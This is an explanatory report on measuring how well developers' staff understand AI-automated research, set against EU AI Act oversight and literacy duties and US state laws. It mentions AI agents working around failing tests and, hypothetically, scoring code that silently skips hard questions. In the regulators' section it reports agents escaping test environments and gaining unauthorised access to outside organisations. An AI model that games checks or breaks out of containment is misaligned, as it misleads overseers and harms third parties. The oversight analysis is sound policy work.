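# Human comprehension metrics as indicators for AI developers and regulators

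## Why anyone would measure how well people understand AI-made research

A human comprehension metric measures how well the people responsible for an AI system understand it. Interest in such metrics has grown because the companies that build the most capable AI models now use those models to do much of the building. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four kinds of work: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Research automation means using AI to do some or all of this work, from suggesting a hypothesis to running a whole study with no person involved. As AI does more of the work, the people who approve it may understand less of it. Developers and regulators could use a comprehension metric to find out whether this is happening, and the result might give them a reason to stop the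 work.

### How the leading developers work now

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity and almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. But quantity matters for comprehension, because an engineer who wants to read all the code added under their name now has about eight times as much to read.

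Code is only part of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which followed in September, also estimated how much of the company's AI research Claude performs, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and "collaborated" or did more on over 90%, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). No measured part of the work was fully autonomous. These estimates are rough because Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, sorted them into categories, and had Claude itself rate how automated each was.

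"Leads" here means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can do all three without understanding the work.

At OpenAI, the other developer with comparable figures, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) worked fewer total hours than the research staff until June 2026. OpenAI calculated that by mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating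 AI development amid slowdown calls*). Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Some of the staff say bluntly that this has weakened their grasp of the work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told MIT Technology Review that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore" and that people manage groups of agents instead, according to Hvylya. Bodkin and colleagues quote franker statements from other OpenAI researchers. Daniel Selsam wrote that colleagues are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven research, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another, who posts as roon, said that staff have no real choice but to have a second copy of the model read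 what the first one produced, and that a generation or so of models ago "people were reading the code".

A handful of people made these remarks, some of them on social media, and nobody can calculate a rate from them. They are also nearly all the public evidence about how well the developers' own staff understand this research. Bodkin and colleagues reviewed the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published and found none on what staff understand.

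### What could go wrong

The most obvious worry is that errors will go unnoticed. AI agents misread requests, leave work half done and sometimes find ways around a failing test instead of fixing the fault. Suppose an agent writes the code that scores a new model, and the code silently skips the hardest questions. The score goes up, the team adopts the change, and later experiments build on it. A person who knew how the scoring worked might find the jump suspicious. In AI research, such a flaw can also end up inside a trained model. Bodkin and colleagues note that it may then be impossible to find, and that removing it requires training the model again.

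Approval also means less when people don't understand the research. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Without that understanding, a person can still sign off on each change but no longer has informed control. An outsider who checks the organisation chart or counts approvals won't see the problem, because a human still approves every change.

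Another reason to measure understanding is that people may have to take over when the AI fails. "Ironies of Automation", a classic 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But skill fades without practice, and an operator who has only been watching has little sense of the current state of the process. The failures that require a human are also unusual, so they demand more skill than the routine work did. Automation can therefore erode the skills needed to keep it safe. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* seems to describe the same problem, saying that on good days everything runs by itself, but on others everything breaks "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

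There are also reasonable arguments on the other side. Chan and colleagues point out that automation could free researchers to spend more time on oversight, that AI agents leave far fuller records than human colleagues do, and that AI tools may help people check more work than they could alone. They compare this to programming. Programmers once wrote in assembly, the language closest to the machine. Now they write in higher-level languages, which a program called a compiler translates, and hardly anyone reads the translation. Software still did roughly what its authors intended, even as it grew more complex.

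The analogy holds only as far as AI agents resemble compilers. A compiler follows fixed rules and rarely makes mistakes, so a programmer who understands the source code knows what the machine will do. A request to an agent in ordinary English specifies much less, and the agent fills in the rest. Still, the argument shows that reading every line is the wrong test of understanding. Developers already use AI to review AI-written code, and people disagree about how far such review could replace human understanding. Researchers can already test whether working through an AI leaves people knowing less.

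### A trial with 52 programmers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran the most direct experiment on this, under a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They recruited 52 people who wrote code in Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The researchers randomly split them into two groups of 26. Both groups could read instructions and search the web, but one also had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete correct solution on request.

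Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and retrieving records while handling missing ones. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. They had to find faults in code, work out what code did, and explain the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because they reasoned that small syntax errors are easy to fix with AI or a web search.

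The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average. That is about 15% of the marks, though Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%, and Anthropic's summary of the trial reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap is roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.738). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in about one trial in a hundred (p = 0.010). The assistant's users finished slightly sooner on average, but chance could easily explain the difference. The time saving was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

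The gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill an overseer most needs. This comparison was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the unaided group learned from its mistakes, since its median participant ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Four participants handed over all the coding and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had the AI generate the code, but then questioned it until they understood what it had written, and they averaged 86%. The groups are too small for the percentages to mean much, and participants chose how to work, so the better scorers may simply have been more curious.

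The trial provides little evidence about experts. It lasted about an hour and tested whether people acquire an understanding of something new. A senior engineer at an AI developer starts with years of knowledge of the system, and the open question is how fast that knowledge becomes outdated. No participant's job depended on knowing Trio. Participants also used a chat assistant, while developers now run agents that work for hours. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to make the loss larger, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

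A second experiment is a little closer to the situation of someone answering for finished work. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes how Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 69 students, researchers and professional developers work both with and without AI, then asked them technical questions about the code they had produced. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but median correctness on the questions fell from 100% to 87.5%. Some managers would accept that modest loss for the extra output, but whether they should depends on which questions participants got wrong.

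### What exactly would be measured

Shen and Tamkin's quiz is a direct test, in which people explain, predict or diagnose something themselves, without AI supplying the answers. A proxy indicator is a figure that may move with understanding but does not test it, such as the number of review comments per thousand lines of code. Proxies are easy to collect because developers' systems already record them, but they can miss large differences in understanding. Six participants had the AI write their code. Those who then asked it follow-up questions scored 86% on the quiz, and those who didn't scored 39%. Shen and Tamkin remark that the two groups otherwise worked in nearly the same way, so a count of AI-written lines would not have separated them. A practical weakness of direct tests is that people cheat. In the first pilot for the trial, about 35% of those told to work without AI used it anyway,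 and stricter warnings reduced that only to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record screens.

A number can also serve as a reporting metric or a threshold. Anthropic's 26% is a reporting metric. The company discloses it, but no action automatically follows if it reaches 40% or 60%. A threshold is a value fixed in advance that triggers a stated action, such as halting a project. Pachocki has proposed something of that kind. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each developer would adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. The developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. A threshold needs much better measurement than a report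 does. A rough score can show that understanding is declining from year to year, but a company that must stop work because it scored 69% against a pass mark of 70% will want to know how much the score would change if someone else asked the questions.

Pachocki's milestone concerns the behaviour of AI systems, which is only one of the things a person might understand. Suppose an engineer has an agent filter duplicate documents out of a model's training data. Understanding the change means knowing what the filter removes, why the team wanted it and how it could go wrong. Understanding the development process means knowing how the filter was accepted, who or what checked it, and what other agents were doing to the same data that week. Understanding the model's behaviour means knowing what the model trained on that data will do, and why. An engineer could understand one of these well but not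 the others, so a developer's report of "understanding" is of little use unless it specifies what was understood.

It also matters whose understanding is measured. No single person can answer for every part of a large research project. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question the people behind selected pieces of work. They ask only that someone on the team be able to answer for each important aspect. A high average score does not ensure this, because five engineers who each score 80% may all have missed the same question, possibly the one about how the system fails. The team standard also has a weakness, since a team can meet it when only one person understands an important aspect, and that person may leave.

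Lastly, giving people the means to understand something doesn't show that they understand it. Manuals, training and clear displays provide the means, as does the EU AI Act's requirement that developers design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand them. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI group had instructions, web search and an assistant they could ask to explain anything, but still averaged about half marks. Some said afterwards that they had been lazy and wished they had read the code more carefully.

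Nobody can yet fully explain why a trained model behaves as it does. Its behaviour comes from an enormous number of numerical settings, which training adjusts and no engineer writes. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, observe that people cannot yet work out that behaviour from the code or the settings. No developer could meet a standard that demanded a full explanation. Bodkin and colleagues therefore ask for thorough understanding of a contribution's design, its implementation and the process behind it, and for familiarity with its results. They ask for no more than the field as a whole knows about the inner causes of model behaviour. The engineer with the duplicate filter would have to say what it removed, how the team checked it and what happened to the model's scores. If the model also got better at arithmetic, the engineer would need to have noticed the improvement,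 but "we don't know why" would be an acceptable explanation.

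## What the EU AI Act says overseers must be able to understand

The EU AI Act of June 2024 already sets binding rules on what the people who oversee an AI system should be able to understand, whereas Bodkin and colleagues have only proposed their standard. Most of these rules apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring.

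The rules bind two kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. A provider develops a system and supplies it, or puts it into service, under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is a deployer, and one that builds a system for its own patients is both. The deployer assigns an overseer to watch the system and step in when needed, but that person has no personal duties under these rules. Whether the rules apply to a developer's own research is a separate question.

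### The provider must make understanding possible

The consolidated text on human oversight in the European Commission's *Article 14* (2026) requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things. It does not require that overseers actually understand the system. Under point (a) of the fourth paragraph, they must be able to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including detecting anomalies. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The other three points cover interpreting the output correctly, disregarding or reversing it, and stopping the system.

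The duty therefore concerns the product, and a provider can comply even if the overseer never learns how the system fails. The duty also covers only "relevant" capacities and limitations, and the oversight measures need only match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider may build measures into the product, such as a flag on low-confidence scores. It may also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read every rejected application.

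Article 14 sets only one numerical requirement, which applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a watch list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border authorities. The article doesn't specify how much either person must know about how the matching works.

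An overseer can learn about a purchased system mostly from its instructions for use, which Article 13 governs. The provider must state the system's purpose, the accuracy it achieved in testing, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or cause harm. Where appropriate, the provider must also report how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires this information to be "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". A provider that lists every limitation could still fail to meet this requirement if deployers can't understand the list. Article 9, on risk management, also requires providers to consider what knowledge and training they can expect a deployer to have, and to train deployers where appropriate.

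### The deployer must choose competent people

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Other paragraphs of Article 26 require deployers to use the system according to its instructions, monitor it, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Deployers can largely decide how to organise their staff to do this. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary published by In Principle, criticises the Act for being clear about its aims for oversight but much less clear about the particular duties of those who use AI.

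Lawyers in continental Europe distinguish a duty of effort from a duty of result, which is useful here. A surgeon owes a patient care and skill but does not promise recovery, so a patient who sues has to show that the surgeon was careless. A courier promises that the parcel will arrive, so a customer whose parcel doesn't arrive need not show what the courier did wrong.

Article 26(2) looks like a duty of result. A deployer that puts an untrained person in charge of oversight has breached it, however hard it looked for a trained one. The required result is competence, but the article does not define competence as understanding the particular system they oversee. The Act's recitals guide interpretation but create no duties. One recital, in the copy that the Future of Life Institute publishes, uses an even firmer verb, providing that oversight measures should, where appropriate, "guarantee"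 that overseers have the necessary competence. Neither the recital nor the article explains what competence is necessary.

Article 14 also places a duty of result on the provider, which must supply a system that people are able to understand. The provider and the deployer can therefore each be responsible for a result without either being responsible for whether the overseer actually understands the system.

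### How the literacy duty lost its "sufficient level"

Article 4, on AI literacy, is the Act's most direct provision on what staff know. It covers all AI systems, high-risk or not, and has applied since February 2025. The Act defines AI literacy broadly, as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Under this definition, someone could be highly AI-literate without knowing anything about the particular system they use.

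In its original form, Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating AI on their behalf. They had to work toward a sufficient level rather than guarantee it, and regulators did little to define that level. In *EU Commission AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, the European Commission announced that its AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, would not impose strict requirements on what counts as sufficient. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, told companies that they did not have to measure what their employees knew.

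In November 2025, the Commission proposed removing companies' duty under Article 4 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The Commission and national governments would instead "encourage" companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) sets out the old and new wording side by side. According to Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series*, the Commission's reason was that the duty could be hard to carry out, especially for smaller companies.

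National governments, negotiating in the Council, kept the encouragement but worried that people might misread it. In February, the Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026) added to the explanatory recital that the change did not affect other duties on training and competence, and named Article 26(2) as an example.

On 26 March 2026, Parliament voted to restore the duty in a weaker form. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026) describes the amendments as placing an explicit obligation on providers and deployers to take measures supporting AI literacy. The original article had required them to take measures to ensure it. The vote was 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

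The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new Article 4 requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" (official text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

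Article 4 still requires companies to make an effort to develop their staff's AI literacy, but it sets no level that staff must reach, so it gives designers of comprehension metrics no pass mark. A company that does nothing is in breach. If a company runs a reasonable course and half the staff then fail a quiz, the results alone do not put it in breach, although they might help a regulator argue that the course was a token one. The new article provides for a European board of national representatives to recommend "common objectives" for literacy, but these would not be binding.

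The final recital omits the Council's reassurance about Article 26(2). This probably matters little, because the regulation doesn't change Articles 13, 14 or 26. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) similarly pointed out that, regardless of the original Article 4, Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to train their overseers.

### Dates and fines

The regulation did change when those other articles start to apply. The date is now 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The recitals give late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, and the exemption covers deployers as well as providers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A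 private employer that installs a hiring system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to assign a competent overseer under Article 26.

The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* sets out the penalties. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that breaches Article 13 or 14, because the list of finable provisions includes Article 16, which requires providers to comply with both. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

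Article 4 is not on that list, but national governments may still set their own penalties for breaching it. Travers Smith's *The EU AI Act's AI literacy requirement*, written about the original version, predicted that regulators would treat poor training mainly as an aggravating factor when punishing other breaches.

An exception applies when one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The AI Office generally supervises such systems and can impose fines up to the same ceiling for breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed". A large developer that sold a hiring system built on its own model could be fined up to 3% of turnover for neglecting AI literacy, while a smaller rival using someone else's model would face only whatever penalty its national law provides.

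### A recruiter who can't say when the system fails

Suppose a vendor with a turnover of €10 million sells a system that scores job applications to a retail chain with a turnover of €2 billion. The sale takes place in 2028, so the rules apply. The system is high-risk because it is on the annex's list and profiles applicants by scoring their likely performance. Listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt, but not if they profile people. This system underrates people returning to work after a long break. The chain has assigned a recruiter to oversee it. A regulator asks the recruiter when the scores are unreliable, and the recruiter doesn't know.

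That answer does not by itself put either company in breach. The regulator has to find out why the recruiter doesn't know.

If the vendor found the weakness in testing and left it out of the instructions, it has breached Article 13 and very likely Article 14 too, since no recruiter could have learned of the flaw from the material supplied. A vendor that never tested for the problem may also be in breach, because the instructions must also cover foreseeable circumstances, and career breaks are common. As a small company, the vendor would face a fine of at most €300,000.

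If the instructions were clear but the chain gave the job to someone with no training and no time to read them, the chain has breached Article 26(2) and can be fined up to €60 million. If it did nothing to support AI literacy among its staff, it has also breached Article 4.

The case is harder if the vendor disclosed the weakness in a statistical appendix, as a table of error rates by length of career gap. The chain's data analysts could read the table, but the recruiter couldn't. The vendor would argue that Article 13 requires information to be comprehensible to deployers, and that the deployer is the whole chain, including its analysts. The regulator would reply that Article 14 concerns the people who do the overseeing, and that a vendor of hiring software should expect them to be recruiters. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but the vendor could still appeal to the phrase "as appropriate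 and proportionate".

Finally, suppose the instructions were clear and the recruiter had experience, authority, enough time and a day's training in the spring, which covered career breaks. By autumn, the recruiter has forgotten that part of the training. The vendor has still complied, and the chain has complied with Article 4. If the instructions called for a manual check of applicants with career breaks and nobody has been doing it, the chain has breached its duty to follow them, but the breach is the missed checks rather than the recruiter's forgetting.

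Otherwise the regulator can rely only on Article 26(2). It could argue that an overseer who can't name the system's main weakness lacks the necessary competence. The chain would answer that it chose a qualified person and trained them, and that the article doesn't require it to check afterwards what they remember. No court has settled this, since the article does not apply until December 2027. If the chain is right, nobody has breached anything, and the recruiter can keep overseeing the system without knowing when it fails.

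### What the texts leave undefined

The Act requires providers to measure a high-risk system's performance, but it has no equivalent requirement for overseers' understanding. Under Article 9, providers must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and the instructions must declare its accuracy. For overseers' understanding, the text relies on words such as "properly", "sufficiently" and "necessary", without a scale for any of them. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), observe that defining when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough remains a challenge. The Commission could help through the guidelines it must issue on applying these articles, which the 2026 amendment extended to cover Article 26.

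Article 14(4) is a little clearer about what overseers must understand, which is the system's relevant capacities and limitations, together with its output. It does not require them to know how engineers built the system, who checked it or why it behaves as it does. But the provider first decides which limitations are relevant, and this is easier for some products than others. A hiring system might have few enough weaknesses to list on a page, while an AI agent that can take on almost any office task can fail in far more ways, and its provider will not have found them all.

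The articles give the least detail on how anyone should demonstrate understanding. They do not require overseers to take a test or deployers to keep a record of what overseers know. But when the AI Office inspects a company it supervises, its officials may ask staff for oral explanations and record the answers, and the Office can impose daily penalties to compel correct and complete answers. An inspector could ask an overseer under what conditions a system fails. If the overseer truthfully replied "I don't know", the inspector would have to decide whether that was good enough, because the Act sets no standard for this.

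## Whether oversight law covers AI used inside the developer

The vendor in the hiring example sold its system to a customer, but AI developers often use their most capable models themselves before anyone outside can, and they may never release some of them. A developer's use of its own model or system inside the company, released or not, is usually called internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules triggered by public release therefore miss the risks of automated research.

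Suppose a California company uses a model it doesn't plan to release to write and run the training experiments for its next commercial product. Staff in San Francisco and a small Dublin office set the model's goals each morning and read its summaries each evening, but none of them can explain how it decides which experiments to abandon. Would any law require the company to notice or address this lack of understanding?

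### Whether the EU AI Act applies at all

Article 2 of the EU AI Act sets out what the Act covers but doesn't mention internal deployment. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) says it is an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment and identifies four phrases in the article's first paragraph that could bring it within the Act's scope.

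The EU AI Act could cover a model used only inside its developer in three ways. The most natural is through "putting into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its Dublin staff access to the model has arguably done this. The Act also applies to deployers located in the EU, so the Dublin office could qualify by using the model, wherever the company built it. Finally, the Act covers foreign companies when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", so it could apply even if only staff in California ran the model, provided that engineers in Dublin used its results.

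The fourth phrase, "placing on the market", is the hardest to apply to internal use. It requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", though the supply can be free of charge. Pistillo notes that another EU regulation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business, but concedes that this reading strains the phrase's ordinary meaning and leaves little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

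The main objection is that this argument concerns AI systems, and the Act treats general-purpose models separately. A model is the trained network, while a system also includes the tools, permissions and interfaces that let the model act. Article 2 covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are marketed. A model that the company never markets therefore seems to be exempt.

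Pistillo replies that a model can't run experiments without access to code and computing power, and that with this access it is part of a system. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

This is a good answer, but it depends on a recital rather than an article. The same recital exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. The company would say that its research fits this exemption. A regulator could reply that the experiments determine what the next product will be, and this argument gets stronger as the model takes over more of the research.

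### The research exclusions

Even if the law generally covers internal deployment, the company could invoke two exclusions. One is Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The company could argue that it uses its model only for research.

Pistillo reads this exclusion narrowly because it contains the word "sole" and requires the company to have developed the system or model specifically for science. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act supports this reading because it distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research and keeps any other AI system used for research and development within the Act.

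The Act doesn't define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. By this distinction, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research. Finding ways to use training chips more efficiently would be product-oriented, as would most of what the Californian company's model does.

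The comparison with chemicals has limits. Pistillo acknowledges that the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but still used for science, and that EU data protection law treats privately funded research and technological development as scientific. Purpose can also be hard to determine. An AI might devise a new learning method worth publishing in a journal, and its developer might then use it to build the next product. A company could reasonably claim the exclusion for a separate system used for basic research, but it would be much harder to claim for a model used daily to train a commercial product.

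Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. In the example, the exclusion covers the company's work on the new commercial model until that model is in use. Pistillo argues that it doesn't cover the company's use of the older model for that work, because the company has already put the older model into service among its own staff.

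That fits the wording well, but the company could keep describing the older model as "in testing" for months while relying on it every day. The Act doesn't define when internal testing becomes internal use. The exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the company would presumably argue that running the model on its own servers counts as laboratory testing.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), by contrast, warns that the Act may cover work that academic researchers assume is exempt, because the exceptions often don't account for how people actually do AI research.

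Overall, the text supports the view that a system is covered if staff in the EU use it every day for product research. The literacy duty in Article 4 would then apply, but Article 14 and the duty to appoint competent overseers apply only if the system is high-risk.

### Whether research automation is high-risk

The company's model isn't part of a regulated product, so it would be high-risk only if it fit one of the sensitive uses in Annex III. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. It has no entry for AI research, but two of its entries nearly cover it.

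One entry covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, which can include data centres. The Act's recitals give the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A model that schedules training runs uses a data centre but doesn't protect it, so this entry wouldn't normally apply, though it might if the company also let the model manage the fire alarms.

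Besides recruitment, the entry on employment covers systems intended to make decisions about promotion or dismissal, to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or to allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. A model that assigns experiments to other AI agents isn't managing workers. But if it also sends finished experiments to engineers for approval, and the company designed it to favour those who approve fastest, it would be allocating tasks based on individual behaviour and would probably be high-risk.

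Even then, the Act might regulate how the model chooses a reviewer but not how it rewrites the company's training code, so the company might not have to make the research itself understandable. Article 14 covers "relevant" capacities and limitations, and the company could argue that only those affecting how the system assigns work to engineers are relevant. It could also avoid the entry by assigning reviews in rotation.

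The European Commission can't easily close this gap. Article 7 lets it add high-risk uses to the annex, but only within the areas already listed. Adding AI research as an area would take new legislation.

### Duties on the most capable models

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models and sets extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A voluntary Code of Practice details how to comply, and several large developers have signed its safety chapter.

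These duties begin before release. The Code calls for risk assessment "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. Pistillo separates this from the question of whether the Act covers internal deployment. The duties apply during development if the company will market the model. If the company will only ever use the model internally, they apply only if that use counts as placing it on the market, which is the question disputed in the argument over Recital 97.

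In the example, a regulator can therefore reach the commercial model more easily than the research model, though reports on the commercial model may mention the research model. Signatories must submit a report on each covered model describing the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that they plan to use to develop it over the next six months. The report must also describe how the covered model has been used, including to develop or oversee other models. The AI Office could learn from such a report that an unreleased model was doing much of the work, but not whether anyone at the company understood that work.

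The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and signatories may proceed with development only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable. A company could decide that poor understanding makes a risk unacceptable, but the Code doesn't require it to. The Code's measure on risk culture comes closest to addressing comprehension, since one of its examples of a healthy culture is an anonymous survey which finds that staff understand the company's safety framework. Such a survey wouldn't show whether engineers know what the company's recent experiments did.

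### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission is now testing how far its powers extend into developers' internal work. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

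In October, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, listed the subjects as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That month the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves AI.

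At a briefing on 25 November, a Commission spokesman confirmed that each company had received two requests and answered both (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*). The second request covered how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not found either company in breach. If it does, it can fine the company up to the same maximum as for breaches of the high-risk rules.

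Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because both companies were testing the models when the incidents happened. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to count an agent's escape as the company putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

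Bloomberg's sources suggested another theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory would matter more to the Californian company, because the official's theory applies only if a model escapes. Under the official's theory, the company's model could spend years running experiments that nobody understood without giving the Commission a reason to act. A duty to assess risks during research could apply even if the model never escaped.

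Even a ruling against OpenAI or Anthropic might not settle the company's case, because their agents were undergoing tests, while the company's model is doing its ordinary job. None of the questions reported so far concern how well staff at OpenAI or Anthropic understand their models or research, either.

### State laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. It requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risk "resulting from the internal use" of those models, as Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable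 schedule they set.

If the Californian company is large enough, it therefore has to consider what its research model could do. But the law concerns disasters, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The company could describe its access controls and automated monitors without giving any evidence that its engineers understand the experiments.

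SB 53 could still give a comprehension metric legal force. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, and California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer's framework promised to pause any project whose engineers failed an oral examination, continuing the project after a failure could be a violation. The risk of a penalty gives a cautious developer a reason not to make that promise.

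New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, the final version requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It probably covers internal use in much the same way as California's law, and it doesn't require developers to show that their staff understand the research.

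Illinois passed its own act in 2026. In a paper that uses figures published that September, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that makes continued development depend on evidence that the responsible people understand it. Their statement does not rule out a law that requires such evidence but attaches no consequence to it.

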